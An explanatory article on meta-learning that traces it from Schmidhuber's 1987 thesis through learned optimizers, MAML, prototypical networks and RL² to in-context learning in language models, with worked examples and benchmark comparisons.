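# Meta-learning: how machines learn to learn, from Schmidhuber's 1987 thesis to MAML and in-context learning

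## What does it mean for a machine to learn how to learn, and how did the idea begin?

Meta-learning, also called learning to learn, is a branch of machine learning in which a system trains on many tasks so that it learns a new one faster or from less data. Ordinary machine learning trains a system to get better at one task, such as sorting spam from other email. The idea of meta-learning dates from the 1980s and became popular in the 2010s through methods such as MAML, which finds good starting weights for a network. Researchers now also use it to help explain how language models pick up a task from examples in their prompt.

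Suppose a birdwatcher has learned the local birds of forty countries. In another country, she studies one photograph of each of five species that are new to her, then correctly identifies most of the birds of those species she sees outdoors. A beginner with the same five photographs would do much worse, because the birdwatcher has learned from the earlier countries what to look at (the bill, the bars on the wing) and what to ignore (the light, the angle, the branch).

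In this example, each country is a task, and the practice countries and the new one all come from the same family of related tasks, called the *task distribution*. The *inner loop* is her fast learning of one country's birds, and the *outer loop* is the slow improvement in that learning over many countries. Her skill depends on the new country resembling the old ones, so practice with the birds of forty countries would help her little with mushrooms.

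Learning a task from a handful of examples is *few-shot learning*, or one-shot learning if there is a single example per class. Researchers usually measure it with an *N-way K-shot* test, in which the system gets K labelled examples of each of N new classes and must tell those classes apart. The birdwatcher passed a 5-way 1-shot test. Her five labelled photographs were the *support set*, and the birds she had to name were the *query set*. A support set and its query set form a *few-shot episode*, a single practice task in training. The outer loop typically adjusts the system based on its mistakes on the query set, because a system could get the support set right just by memorizing it.

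Most meta-learning systems are neural networks. A network's *weights* are the adjustable numbers that determine what output it computes from an input. *Gradient descent* is the usual way of setting them: work out, for every weight, which direction of change would reduce the error on some examples, move each weight a small step that way, and repeat. In symbols,

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha \nabla f(\theta_t),$$

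where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $f$ for the error, $\nabla f$ for the direction in which the error rises fastest and $\alpha$ for the size of the step. People came up with that formula. Much of the early work on meta-learning was about whether a machine could come up with a better one.

### The thesis of 1987

In his 1987 diploma thesis, *Evolutionary Principles in Self-Referential Learning*, Schmidhuber argued that no small set of algorithms could capture the essence of learning. A learner needs many strategies, each suited to some context, and the strategies and the conditions for using them are too rich for a programmer to write down. So the system should learn the strategies too, treating every problem as at least two problems: solving it and improving the strategies used to solve it. Improving strategies is also a problem, so the same reasoning applies at each higher level, which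 explains the "meta-meta-meta" in the subtitle.

Schmidhuber thought the way to make a machine learn how to learn was to apply some initial strategies to themselves. This requires a representation that lets the system inspect and change all of its own relevant parts. It also requires some evolutionary pressure, so that the system organizes itself in a way that makes sense in its environment.

He proposed two approaches. One drew on symbolic programs such as EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980 and which applied rules of thumb to its own rules of thumb. The other drew on neural networks, associative networks and genetic algorithms (which breed solutions by mutation and selection), and led to what Schmidhuber called self-referential associating learning mechanisms. To illustrate these, he wrote a small programming language that could refer to and extend itself, and put it under pressure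 to organize itself. In his 2020 account, *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)*, Schmidhuber writes that the thesis also applied genetic programming, the breeding of computer programs, to itself, to breed better ways of breeding programs.

In a set of slides, Schmidhuber (2017) called the thesis the "first concrete design of recursively self-improving AI". He was more modest in the 1987 thesis itself, where he wrote that his empirical results did not show concrete cases of self-reference and that the available computers were clearly too weak to make such cases likely in a reasonable time. He said the work was meant more to inspire than to give practical guidance. The two descriptions are compatible if the later one refers only to the design, since the thesis provides very little evidence that a machine can improve how it learns.

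Schmidhuber still reserves the name "true metalearning" for systems that can rewrite their own learning algorithm in any computable way. Most researchers work on a narrower version, in which they write a fixed outer loop that improves an inner loop.

In *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix* (1993), Schmidhuber extended the ambition to neural networks. He designed a network that could read and change its own weights and so, in principle, run and improve its own learning algorithm. Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues pointed out in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (2016) that the generality of such learning rules makes them very difficult to train.

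Others were working on related ideas. In 1990 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed replacing backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients, with a simple learned formula for changing a network's weights. That same year Cotter and Conwell showed that a network can learn without changing its weights.

### A network that learns with frozen weights

Cotter and Conwell's result is possible because a recurrent network (one with loops that carry signals from each step to the next) can store information in two places. One is its weights, and the other is its activations, the signals that circulate in the loops and change at every step. If the weights encode a learning procedure, the activations can hold what the network has learned so far about the current task.

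Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell (2001), in *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation*, used gradient descent to find the learning procedure. Many earlier attempts had relied on evolutionary search, which takes too much computation for large networks. They treated every recurrent network as already a learner of this kind, and one with random weights as "simply a very inefficient learning machine". Gradient descent on the weights should then make it more efficient. They tried several recurrent designs, including the LSTM (long short-term memory), which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had published in 1997. An LSTM has memory cells that can hold a value for many steps, and gates that control when new information gets in.

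In the simplest experiment, the tasks were the sixteen Boolean functions of two inputs, such as AND, OR and XOR. Each function assigns a 0 or a 1 to each of the four possible input pairs. At every step, the network received two random inputs and the correct answer for the previous step's inputs, and it had to output the answer for the current ones. Because of this delay, the network could not copy the answer, and it had to remember the previous inputs to make use of it. The function changed every 256 steps, and no input marked the change.

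The outer loop was ordinary gradient descent, which made 800 passes over 100 such stretches in random order, 25,600 examples in all. The training data made this meta-learning. With data from one function, gradient descent would have produced a network that computes that function. But this data came from different functions, and the correct output for the input pair (1, 1) is 1 under AND and 0 under XOR, so no fixed response could be right throughout. Gradient descent could reduce the error only by finding weights that encoded a way to work out the current function from recent answers.

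After training, the researchers froze the weights and ran the network on new sequences. The error jumped whenever the function changed, then died away in about ten steps. This is close to the best possible, because being sure of a Boolean function requires seeing all four input pairs, which takes a little over eight random draws on average.

The network needed a lot of training before it could learn this quickly. It made 800 passes through 25,600 examples, which comes to about 20 million examples. Its task was also easy, since the test functions came from the same sixteen used in training and the network only had to recognize which one it was given. Younger and colleagues examined the memory cells and found a four-digit binary code for the sixteen functions.

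The quadratic functions are a better test. These had the form

$$y = ax_1^2 + bx_2^2 + cx_1x_2 + dx_1 + ex_2 + f,$$

with six coefficients anywhere between −1 and 1, so practically every function in the test was new to the network. A larger LSTM, after 25,000 passes through its training data, learned such a function in about 35 steps according to the table of results (the figure in the abstract is 30). The mean squared error was 0.00068, on outputs between 0.2 and 0.8. In principle six exact examples are enough to solve for six coefficients, so the procedure was fast without being anywhere near optimal.

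Here the memory cells held continuous values. Another signal in the network shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the step number, and Younger and colleagues believed the network used it to give early errors more influence. Engineers do something similar when they begin training with large steps and shrink them later. The third family consisted of the functions that a single artificial neuron with three parameters can compute, and for these the cells stored three continuous values. So in two of the three cases, the network's memory clearly matched what there was to learn about a task, though nobody had told the network what that was.

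Only the LSTM succeeded fully. The researchers attributed this to its memory loops, which preserve a value unchanged, and its gates, which keep irrelevant input from overwriting that value. The basic arrangement, in which the weights stay fixed and learning happens in the activations, reappeared much later in the reinforcement learning method RL² and in the in-context learning of language models.

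### Learned optimizers

A learned optimizer divides the work between two networks. Andrychowicz and colleagues kept the ordinary picture of training, in which a network's weights change step by step, and replaced only the formula for the step. Where gradient descent has $-\alpha\nabla f(\theta_t)$, they put the output $g_t$ of a second network, an LSTM with weights $\phi$ of its own:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + g_t(\nabla f(\theta_t), \phi).$$

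The LSTM receives the gradient and outputs the change to make. The outer loop adjusts $\phi$, again by gradient descent, to minimize

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_f\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f(\theta_t)\right],$$

the total error over a training run of $T$ steps, averaged over problems $f$ from the task distribution. (Counting the error at every step, and not only at the end, gives the outer loop much more to go on.) What such a system learns about a new task ends up in the changed weights $\theta$, where it stays. The network of 2001 held it in activations, and lost it when the next function came along.

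A network that proposed changes to tens of thousands of weights at once would have been impractically large, so Andrychowicz and colleagues used one small LSTM, with two layers of 20 units, and applied it to each weight separately. When training a small network to read handwritten digits, it beat the standard optimizer Adam and the other hand-designed optimizers they tried, all with tuned step sizes. It kept its lead when they doubled the network's hidden units or added a second hidden layer. It failed when they replaced the sigmoid, the S-shaped function that each unit applied to its input, with the ReLU, which turns negative values into zero. An engineer would consider that a minor change and keep using Adam, but it lay outside the task distribution on which the learned optimizer had been trained.

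This weakness has persisted in the field ever since. In *Celo2*, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) attributed the limited practical use of learned optimizers to it and to the amount of computation the outer loop requires. Their main example is VeLO, a learned optimizer from 2022. Its outer loop took 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU is one of Google's AI chips), roughly ten times the computation used to train the language model GPT-3, yet VeLO still failed to generalize to tasks with more than 600 million parameters (weights).

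Their own optimizer, Celo2, needed 4.5 GPU-hours of outer-loop training on four tasks of classifying 8-by-8-pixel images. It then trained a language model of 1.3 billion parameters and did better than both VeLO and a well-tuned AdamW, the common variant of Adam. It succeeded partly because it had less to learn, since it rescales every update to a standard size and lets the user choose the step size. It also uses a mathematical operation from Muon, a recent hand-designed optimizer, so it is a hybrid of learned and hand-designed parts.

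Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, improved the outer loop by restarting practice runs from late, difficult points where earlier runs had stalled, so that less computation went on opening steps the optimizer already handled well. Their version of Celo2 beat AdamW and Muon on language models of 30 million and 124 million parameters. Learned optimizers now take little computation and are fairly robust, but at 1.3 billion parameters, the largest size in the comparison, the hand-designed Muon still had the lowest error. Even that size is small next to current commercial models.

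### Learning rules that machines discover

The most impressive learned rule so far comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, trained a rule only on toy environments and found that it worked to some extent on Atari video games. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *disco rl*, describe its successor, DiscoRL, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature*.

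A conventional reinforcement learning algorithm specifies what an agent should predict, such as the future reward after an action, and how its weights should change with experience. In DiscoRL, a separate meta-network does this instead. It takes in the agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and outputs targets for the agent's behaviour and predictions to move towards. Some of these predictions have no predefined meaning. The meta-network starts out random, so it is useless as a learning rule at first. A large population of agents learns under it, each in its own environment, and the outer loop adjusts the meta-network to improve the agents' performance. The rule is then fixed and used to train new agents from scratch.

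A first version of the rule, discovered using 57 Atari games, also worked in two other collections of games that weren't used to discover it. The team then added those collections to the training environments to produce Disco103, named for its 103 training environments. Oh and colleagues found that DiscoRL matched or beat the best existing algorithms on several benchmarks, and that the rule improved as they increased the number and variety of training environments. Discovering Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 TPU cores.

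Independent tests of the released rule, Disco103, have been less favorable. In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) compared it with DQN, a hand-designed algorithm from 2015, on six games, and DQN did better on four. The agents were small and trained for 4 million steps, whereas DeepMind's Atari evaluation used large image-processing agents and 200 million steps, so the result is better evidence of how well the rule transfers to other settings than of its best performance. In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) paired Disco103 agents with partners that were also learning, a situation that was not part of the rule's discovery. In a short navigation task, the team's score rose while the Disco103 agent's own contribution got slightly worse. With eight times as much training, Disco103 overtook MAPPO, a hand-designed method for teams. In a cooking game, MAPPO scored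 18.5 with the partner it had trained with but only 3.0 with unfamiliar partners, while Disco103 scored 10.0 with unfamiliar partners.

DiscoRL's rule is a neural network, which makes it hard to read. In *RLDiscover*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite the code of standard reinforcement learning algorithms, kept the versions that trained better agents, and repeated the process. Scores improved on all 26 combinations of task and algorithm, with median gains of 32% to 84% depending on the algorithm. On nine of the tasks, when the search started from strong open-source code, the median gain was only 2.6%, so much of the larger gains probably came from starting with plain code. The new programs are readable, so people can see what the search changed. In 16 of 17 cases for one algorithm, it had arrived at an error measure that is less sensitive to outliers.

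Evolving programs through selection, with a language model now supplying the mutations, is close in spirit to what Schmidhuber had in mind in 1987. But people wrote the selection procedure, and the search doesn't change it. People also wrote the outer loops of DiscoRL and Celo2, which stay fixed too, so none of these systems goes beyond the first "meta" in his subtitle.

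## How do matching networks, prototypical networks and MAML learn from a few examples?

The methods that made few-shot learning popular in 2016 and 2017 learn less than a learned optimizer, which has to learn a whole rule for changing weights. In matching networks and prototypical networks, researchers design the rule for using the support set, and the outer loop learns only an *embedding*, the list of numbers a network produces for an input, so that similar inputs lie close together. In MAML, the inner loop is plain gradient descent, and the outer loop learns the *initialization*, the weights from which gradient descent starts.

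### Matching networks

Neural networks learn slowly partly because every training example has to make its way into the weights through many small updates. A nearest-neighbour classifier avoids this. It stores the labelled examples and gives a new input the label of the closest one, so it can take in a new class immediately. But it needs a good measure of closeness, and comparing raw pixels is a bad one, since two photographs of the same dog can differ in almost every pixel. Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning*, combined the two approaches. A network learns the embedding, and a weighted vote among the support examples does the classifying:

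$$\hat{y} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} a(\hat{x}, x_i)\, y_i, \qquad a(\hat{x}, x_i) = \frac{e^{c(f(\hat{x}),\, g(x_i))}}{\sum_{j} e^{c(f(\hat{x}),\, g(x_j))}}.$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the query, $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the support examples and their labels, and $f$ and $g$ are embedding networks (often the same network). The function $c$ is cosine similarity, which measures how nearly two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The attention weights $a$ add up to 1, so the probability of a class is the total weight of its support examples. To handle new classes, the user provides a new support set without changing the network.

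Vinyals and colleagues followed the rule that "test and train conditions must match" when training their network. If the test will be 5-way 1-shot, the network trains on 5-way 1-shot episodes, each with a new random set of training classes. After each episode, the outer loop adjusts the embedding to raise the probability of the correct query labels.

One of their tests was Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. Given one drawing each of 20 new characters, a matching network classified 93.8% of further drawings correctly, compared with 69.5% for nearest neighbours on an ordinary classifier's features. A matching network trained on Omniglot and then tested on handwritten digits got only 72%, even though there were just ten classes to choose from, while the ordinary classifier got about 63%. Vinyals and colleagues warned that the method stops working when the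 test tasks differ greatly from the training tasks.

### Prototypical networks

Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, simplified the vote. They averaged the embedded support examples of each class $k$ into a single point, the prototype $\mathbf{c}_k$, and compared the query with the prototypes only:

$$\mathbf{c}_k = \frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{x_i \in S_k} f(x_i), \qquad p(y=k \mid x) = \frac{e^{-\lVert f(x)-\mathbf{c}_k\rVert^2}}{\sum_{k'} e^{-\lVert f(x)-\mathbf{c}_{k'}\rVert^2}}.$$

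$S_k$ is the set of support examples of class $k$. The second formula, a *softmax* over negative squared distances, gives each class a probability. The probabilities add up to 1, and the class with the nearest prototype gets the highest.

Suppose the embedding is a single number, the two support examples of class A land at 0 and 2, those of class B land at 3 and 5, and the query lands at 2.2. The prototypes are 1 and 4, and the squared distances from the query are 1.44 and 3.24. The probability of A is

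$$\frac{e^{-1.44}}{e^{-1.44}+e^{-3.24}} \approx 0.86.$$

A matching network that used the same squared distances would weight all four examples separately. The A example at 2 would get 64% of the weight, the B example at 3 would get 35%, and the other two would get almost none, so the probability of A would be about 0.65. Both methods choose A, but the prototypical network gives A a higher probability because it represents class B by the average of its examples, at 4, which is farther from the query than the B example at 3.

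The prototypical rule is also a linear classifier, meaning that it scores each class with a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers plus a constant. Expanding the square shows why:

$$-\lVert f(x)-\mathbf{c}_k\rVert^2 = -\lVert f(x)\rVert^2 + 2\mathbf{c}_k^\top f(x) - \lVert\mathbf{c}_k\rVert^2.$$

The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax. The remaining terms are a linear function of the embedding, with weights $2\mathbf{c}_k$ and constant $-\lVert\mathbf{c}_k\rVert^2$. In the example, an embedding $z$ has a score of $2z-1$ for A and $8z-16$ for B. The scores are equal at $z=2.5$, halfway between the prototypes.

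A linear rule can fail badly. If class A had examples at 0 and 10 and class B had examples at 4 and 6, both prototypes would be 5 and the classifier could not separate the classes, but a matching network could. Snell and colleagues thought this mattered little in practice because the embedding network can learn to arrange each class in a single cluster. They also thought a simple rule is less likely to overfit (fit accidents of the few examples it has) when there is very little data.

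### MAML

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, wanted a method that was not limited to classification. MAML works with any model that gradient descent can train, and it adds no parameters to the model. For each task $i$ in a batch, the inner loop takes one or more gradient steps from the shared initialization $\theta$. With a single step,

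$$\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha\nabla \mathcal{L}_i^{S}(\theta),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_i^{S}$ is the loss, or error, on the task's support set. The outer loop looks for the initialization that gives the lowest total loss on the query sets after those steps:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \mathcal{L}_i^{Q}(\theta_i').$$

Nothing in this objective rewards $\theta$ for doing well before the inner step.

The outer loop also uses gradient descent, so it needs to know how the final loss depends on the starting point. That dependence runs through the inner step, which already contains a gradient. By the chain rule,

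$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_i^{Q}(\theta_i') = \left(I - \alpha\nabla^2\mathcal{L}_i^{S}(\theta)\right)\nabla\mathcal{L}_i^{Q}(\theta_i').$$

This is the "gradient through a gradient". $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\nabla^2$ stands for the second derivatives, which measure how fast the gradient changes as the weights change. The bracket gives how much of a small shift in the starting point remains after the inner step. Calculating it takes a lot of computation, so Finn and colleagues also tried a first-order version that drops the bracket and keeps the gradient at the adapted weights $\theta_i'$.

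The difference appears even in a model with one weight and two tasks. Suppose the losses are $\tfrac12\theta^2$ and $\tfrac32(\theta-4)^2$, the step size is 0.25, and each task uses the same loss for support and query. The best weight is 0 for the first task and 4 for the second. One gradient step covers a quarter of the distance to 0 on the first task and three quarters of the distance to 4 on the second, because the second loss is three times as steep.

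Joint training minimizes the sum of the two losses before any adaptation, which gives $\theta=3$. MAML minimizes the sum after one gradient step on each task. That step moves the weight to $0.75\theta$ on the first task and to $4+0.25(\theta-4)$ on the second, so the sum is $0.28125\,\theta^2 + 0.09375\,(\theta-4)^2$, which is smallest at $\theta=1$. The first-order version of MAML converges where the gradients at the two adapted weights sum to zero, $0.75\theta + 0.75(\theta-4) = 0$, which gives $\theta=2$.

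| Method | Starting weight | Summed loss before the step | Summed loss after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 3 | 6 | 2.625 |
| MAML | 1 | 14 | 1.125 |
| First-order MAML | 2 | 8 | 1.5 |

Before learning begins, MAML's starting point is much worse than the other two. It is near the solution to the task that gradient descent learns slowly, and the inner loop is used to learn the task that gradient descent learns quickly.

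Finn and colleagues saw a similar contrast with a real network. Each task was a sine wave with its own height and horizontal shift, and the network had to predict the curve from a few points on it. Joint training did badly because different waves require different outputs for the same input, so the network learned a compromise. It then overfitted severely when fine-tuned on five points. The MAML network fitted a new wave from five points. Even when all the points lay in one half of the input range, it got the other half roughly right, so the initialization had captured something about the shape of sine waves. It also kept improving over further gradient steps, although it had been trained to perform well after only one.

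### The scores on miniImageNet

The usual benchmark for these methods was miniImageNet, which Vinyals and colleagues built from 100 classes of the large photograph collection ImageNet, with 600 small colour images of each. Random guessing scores 20% on a 5-way test. The first two rows below come from Sachin Ravi and Hugo Larochelle, who ran the earlier methods on a new split of the classes, which later work adopted.

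| Method | 5-way 1-shot | 5-way 5-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours on an ordinary classifier's features | 41.1% | 51.0% |
| Matching networks | 43.6% | 55.3% |
| Prototypical networks | 49.4% | 68.2% |
| MAML | 48.7% | 63.1% |

First-order MAML scored 48.1% and 63.2%, practically the same as the full version, and made the network's computations about 33% faster. Finn and colleagues suggested that networks of this kind are nearly linear over short distances, so that their second derivatives are close to zero. (The toy losses above are strongly curved, which is why the shortcut was costly there.)

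With one example per class, the prototype is that example, so matching and prototypical networks are identical if they use the same distance. The gap between them in the 1-shot column therefore can't come from prototypes. Snell and colleagues also replaced cosine similarity with squared Euclidean distance and trained on episodes with 20 or 30 classes, even though the test had five. Both changes helped matching networks too. Training with more classes departs from the rule that training should mimic the test, but it probably helps because telling 20 classes apart forces the network to learn finer distinctions.

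### Learning quickly or reusing features

MAML's scores might come from an initialization that lets the whole network change substantially in a few steps. Or the network might already contain features that suit the new classes, so the inner loop needs to change very little. Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019), in *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, tested this by training networks with MAML as usual and then freezing layers during adaptation to the test tasks. The last layer still has to adapt, because its first output may stand for "dog" in one task and "airplane" in the next. With all the other layers frozen, 1-shot accuracy fell from 46.9% to 46.3% and 5-shot accuracy from 63.1% to 61.0%.

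So nearly all of MAML's performance on this benchmark came from *feature reuse*. Raghu and colleagues also trained a network whose inner loop adapted only the last layer, then removed that layer at test time. The network instead classified images by a cosine-weighted vote among the support examples, as in a matching network. It scored 48.0% and 62.2% with no gradient steps at test time. Adapting only the last layer also matched or beat full MAML on the simulated robot tasks they tried, so the result was not limited to photographs.

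That leaves open how best to learn the features. Using the same cosine vote for every network, Raghu and colleagues got 48.4% and 61.5% after MAML training, but 39.7% and 54.4% after ordinary training to classify all the training classes. This suggests that training on few-shot episodes still helps a network learn good features.

### Comparison with ordinary pretraining

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification*, challenged even that. They used ordinary *pretraining*, merging the training classes of miniImageNet into one problem and training a network to classify them all. They then froze the network, discarded its last layer and fitted a new linear layer to the support examples of each test task. This scored 62.0% in the 1-shot test and 79.6% in the 5-shot test, far above MAML.

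The comparison with MAML is unfair, though, because Tian and colleagues used ResNet-12, a much larger network. A better comparison is MetaOptNet, a 2019 meta-learning method that trains features through an inner loop that fits a linear classifier. On the same type of network, it scored 62.6% in the 1-shot test and 78.6% in the 5-shot test. The 1-shot difference is within the margin of error, and pretraining was one point ahead in the 5-shot test. On a larger benchmark, tieredImageNet, pretraining led by about three points or more in both tests. With a small four-layer network, pretraining scored 55.3% and 71.6% on miniImageNet, well above prototypical networks of similar size. So network size explains much of the lead over MAML, but meta-learning had no clear advantage once the networks were comparable.

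Ordinary training did much better here than in the experiments of Raghu and colleagues, probably in part because Tian and colleagues fitted a linear layer as the last step. When they classified by nearest neighbours instead, the 5-shot score of their large network dropped from 78.3% to 70.0% (both figures are from before some final refinements). Their small network also had more filters per layer than the one Raghu and colleagues used, and the training details differed.

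Tian and colleagues also explained why pretraining works on this benchmark. The classes are consistent across tasks, so a robin belongs to the same class in every episode, and the small problems combine into one large classification problem. Sine waves don't combine in this way, because the right output for a given input changes from wave to wave. The Boolean functions that Younger and colleagues used in 2001 conflict in the same way. Photograph tasks can conflict too, if the meaning of the outputs changes between tasks. When Raghu and colleagues trained one network jointly on all the few-shot tasks under that condition, its features were worse than those of an untrained network. Tian and colleagues accordingly limited their conclusion to few-shot classification and said that methods like MAML might still be preferable elsewhere, such as in reinforcement learning.

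Miranda, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Pre-Training Truly Better than Meta-Learning?*, defended MAML on image classification. They compared it with pretraining on 21 benchmarks, using the same network and optimizer for both and training every model until it stopped improving. They also measured how much the tasks within each benchmark differed. Pretraining was more accurate on average when the tasks were similar, and MAML was more accurate when they were diverse. The margins were 0.09 and 0.105 standard deviations of accuracy, respectively, both well below the 0.2 that statisticians conventionally call a small effect.

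The win counts overstate MAML's advantage. On the diverse benchmarks, MAML won 18 comparisons, pretraining won 6, and 18 showed no real difference, but 16 of the 42 used a single dataset with networks of different sizes. Results on individual datasets also varied far more than the averages. Among the benchmarks with similar tasks, pretraining won by more than a standard deviation on flowers in some runs, and MAML won by as much on birds. Diversity may matter, but something else about the datasets evidently matters more. Still, Miranda and colleagues give good reason to doubt that pretraining always wins, though they acknowledge that MAML is harder to train, especially with large models.

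### Newer tests

In all these benchmarks, the test classes are new but come from the same collection as the training classes, so the learner gets plenty of training data that resembles the test. *Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?* (Galan-Cuenca, Saval-Calvo and Gallego, 2026) measured how much this helps on eight datasets, ranging from photographs to medical scans and handwritten music. It tested matching networks, prototypical networks and a related method, relation networks, but not MAML. Compared with training on the support set alone, earlier training on other classes from the same dataset raised accuracy by an average of 33.4 percentage points, while earlier training on a different dataset raised it by 23.8 points. A team with a rare kind of image and no large collection of similar ones should therefore expect lower accuracy than on these benchmarks.

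The difference was only about 2 points on miniImageNet, so the critique barely changes the scores above. The difference was much larger for specialized material such as historical symbols. The study also helps explain why freezing MAML's layers had hurt performance so little. Fine-tuning the networks on the support set added 7.7 points on average when they had been trained on a different dataset, but only 1.4 points when they had been trained on the same one. Features that already suit the new task need little adapting, and the standard benchmarks mostly train and test on the same dataset.

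MAML outperformed joint pretraining more clearly in a recent neuroscience study. In *Robust Neural Stimulation Response Modeling Through Meta-Learning and Pretraining*, Bryan, Muir and colleagues (2026) predicted how a monkey's brain activity would respond to pulses of light aimed at neurons that had been made light-sensitive. They treated each recording session as a task because the stimulation sites, timing and number of working electrodes varied between sessions. The data came from 40 sessions with two monkeys. In each of 20 random splits, the researchers trained the model on half the sessions, calibrated it with a small amount of data from each of the other sessions, and then tested it on those sessions.

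They used first-order MAML with an inner loop that adjusted only 15 numbers describing the session. Calibration also refitted the layers that translate a session's electrodes into a common format. With 1,000 calibration trials, the MAML model predicted an average of 39.7% of the variation in the recordings (an $R^2$ of 0.397). The same architecture with joint pretraining reached an $R^2$ of 0.345, and a model trained on the new session alone reached 0.167. Joint pretraining therefore accounted for more than three quarters of the improvement over starting from scratch, and MAML accounted for the rest. With 5,000 calibration trials, MAML reached 0.424 and the single-session model reached 0.398, a difference that was no longer statistically significant.

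## How can a network learn a new task while its weights stay fixed?

Unlike MAML, the LSTM of 2001 learned each task with its weights frozen, and in 2016 two groups applied the same approach to reinforcement learning. This problem is harder because an agent sees only the reward for the action it took, whereas the 2001 network received the correct answer at every step, whatever it had guessed. The agent therefore has to learn how to gather information as well as how to use it.

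### RL²

In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) treated the design of a fast reinforcement learning algorithm as a reinforcement learning problem, hence the name. Each *trial* begins with a new environment from the task distribution, such as a maze with a new layout. The agent goes through several *episodes* in that environment, each a run from start to finish. At every step, a recurrent network receives the agent's observation, its last action, the reward for that action and a signal that marks the end of an episode, then outputs the next action. The network's memory carries over between episodes within a trial and is reset before the next trial.

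The outer loop is an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, which slowly adjusts the weights to raise the total reward over a trial. Early exploration can increase this total. Suppose one slot machine pays out 60% of the time, and another is equally likely to pay out every time or never. For a single pull, the first machine is better (0.6 against 0.5). With ten pulls, the agent should try the second machine first. Half the time it wins all ten pulls. Otherwise it loses one pull, switches to the first machine and earns 5.4 on average from the other nine. Its expected total is therefore 7.7, compared with 6 from using only the first machine. This works only if the agent remembers the result of the first pull, so the outer loop favours weights that store results and act on them.

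The main test also used slot machines. Each arm had a fixed probability of paying 1, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and otherwise paid 0. The strongest method used for comparison was the Gittins index, a rule that scores each arm by both its record so far and the value of learning more about it. The table shows the total reward, averaged over 1,000 problems.

| Arms | Pulls | Random choice | Thompson sampling | UCB1 | Gittins index | RL² |
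|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 100 | 49.9 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 | 100 | 49.8 | 64.5 | 84.3 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| 10 | 500 | 249.0 | 429.5 | 437.1 | 437.8 | 432.5 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

RL² could slightly beat the Gittins index in short trials because the index is optimal for an endless series of pulls whose rewards count less the later they come, and the researchers had to approximate it. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, RL² fell clearly behind. When Duan and colleagues trained the same network to imitate the choices of the Gittins strategy, it performed as well as that strategy. The network could therefore carry out a better strategy than the one the outer loop had found.

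In a test on mazes it had never seen, the agent received only images and had two episodes to find the same target in each maze. It took an average of 52 steps to reach the target in the first episode and 39 in the second. It sometimes forgot where the target was and searched again.

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) developed the same method in parallel at DeepMind, in *Learning to reinforcement learn*. On two-armed bandit problems with 100 pulls, their network beat Thompson sampling and UCB but not the Gittins index. Its performance dropped to chance when they removed the reward from its inputs, which confirms that it was learning from rewards during the test. They stressed that the learned procedure can be very different from the algorithm that trains it, with its own learning rate and way of exploring, because training fits it to the task distribution.

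### The Adaptive Agent

DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, applied this recipe on a much larger scale. Their agent, AdA, acts in simulated 3D worlds where objects combine according to rules that may be hidden. A yellow sphere that touches a black cube might turn into something useful, for example, or both might vanish. The agent has to experiment, and each episode lasts only 10 to 40 seconds. (The paper swaps the words "trial" and "episode"; the RL² usage applies here.)

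The team replaced the recurrent network with a *transformer*, the type of network behind today's language models. Its attention layers let each new step draw directly on stored information from many earlier steps. A plain recurrent network of the same size failed to adapt in these worlds. An automatic curriculum selected tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent at that point in training, which worked much better than choosing tasks at random.

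AdA improved with further episodes on more than 80% of 1,000 new tasks from the same generator. On 30 hand-designed tasks, its scores rose about as quickly as those of human players, though the players complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores. AdA failed at a task that required using one object to move another, which almost never came up in training. It also needed 100 billion training steps to become able to learn this quickly.

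It is hard to tell what algorithm such a network has learned. Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, studied this in a small transformer that received a record of another agent's exploration of a maze and had to choose the best moves. In simple grid mazes, it made nearly optimal choices after the reward had appeared in the record once, and in over 60% of tests it took shortcuts that were not in the record. Its method matched neither standard kind of reinforcement learning, which either learns the value of each action from experience or plans ahead with a model of the environment. The network computed partial results while reading the record, stored them alongside the raw experience and looked them up when choosing a move.

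### The prompt as an inner loop

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described the language model GPT-3 in the same terms. The outer loop is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word of a huge collection of text. The inner loop, which the paper called *in-context learning*, happens as the model reads a prompt. If the prompt gives "house" for *maison* and "cat" for *chat*, and then gives *chien*, the model continues with "dog" without any change to its weights.

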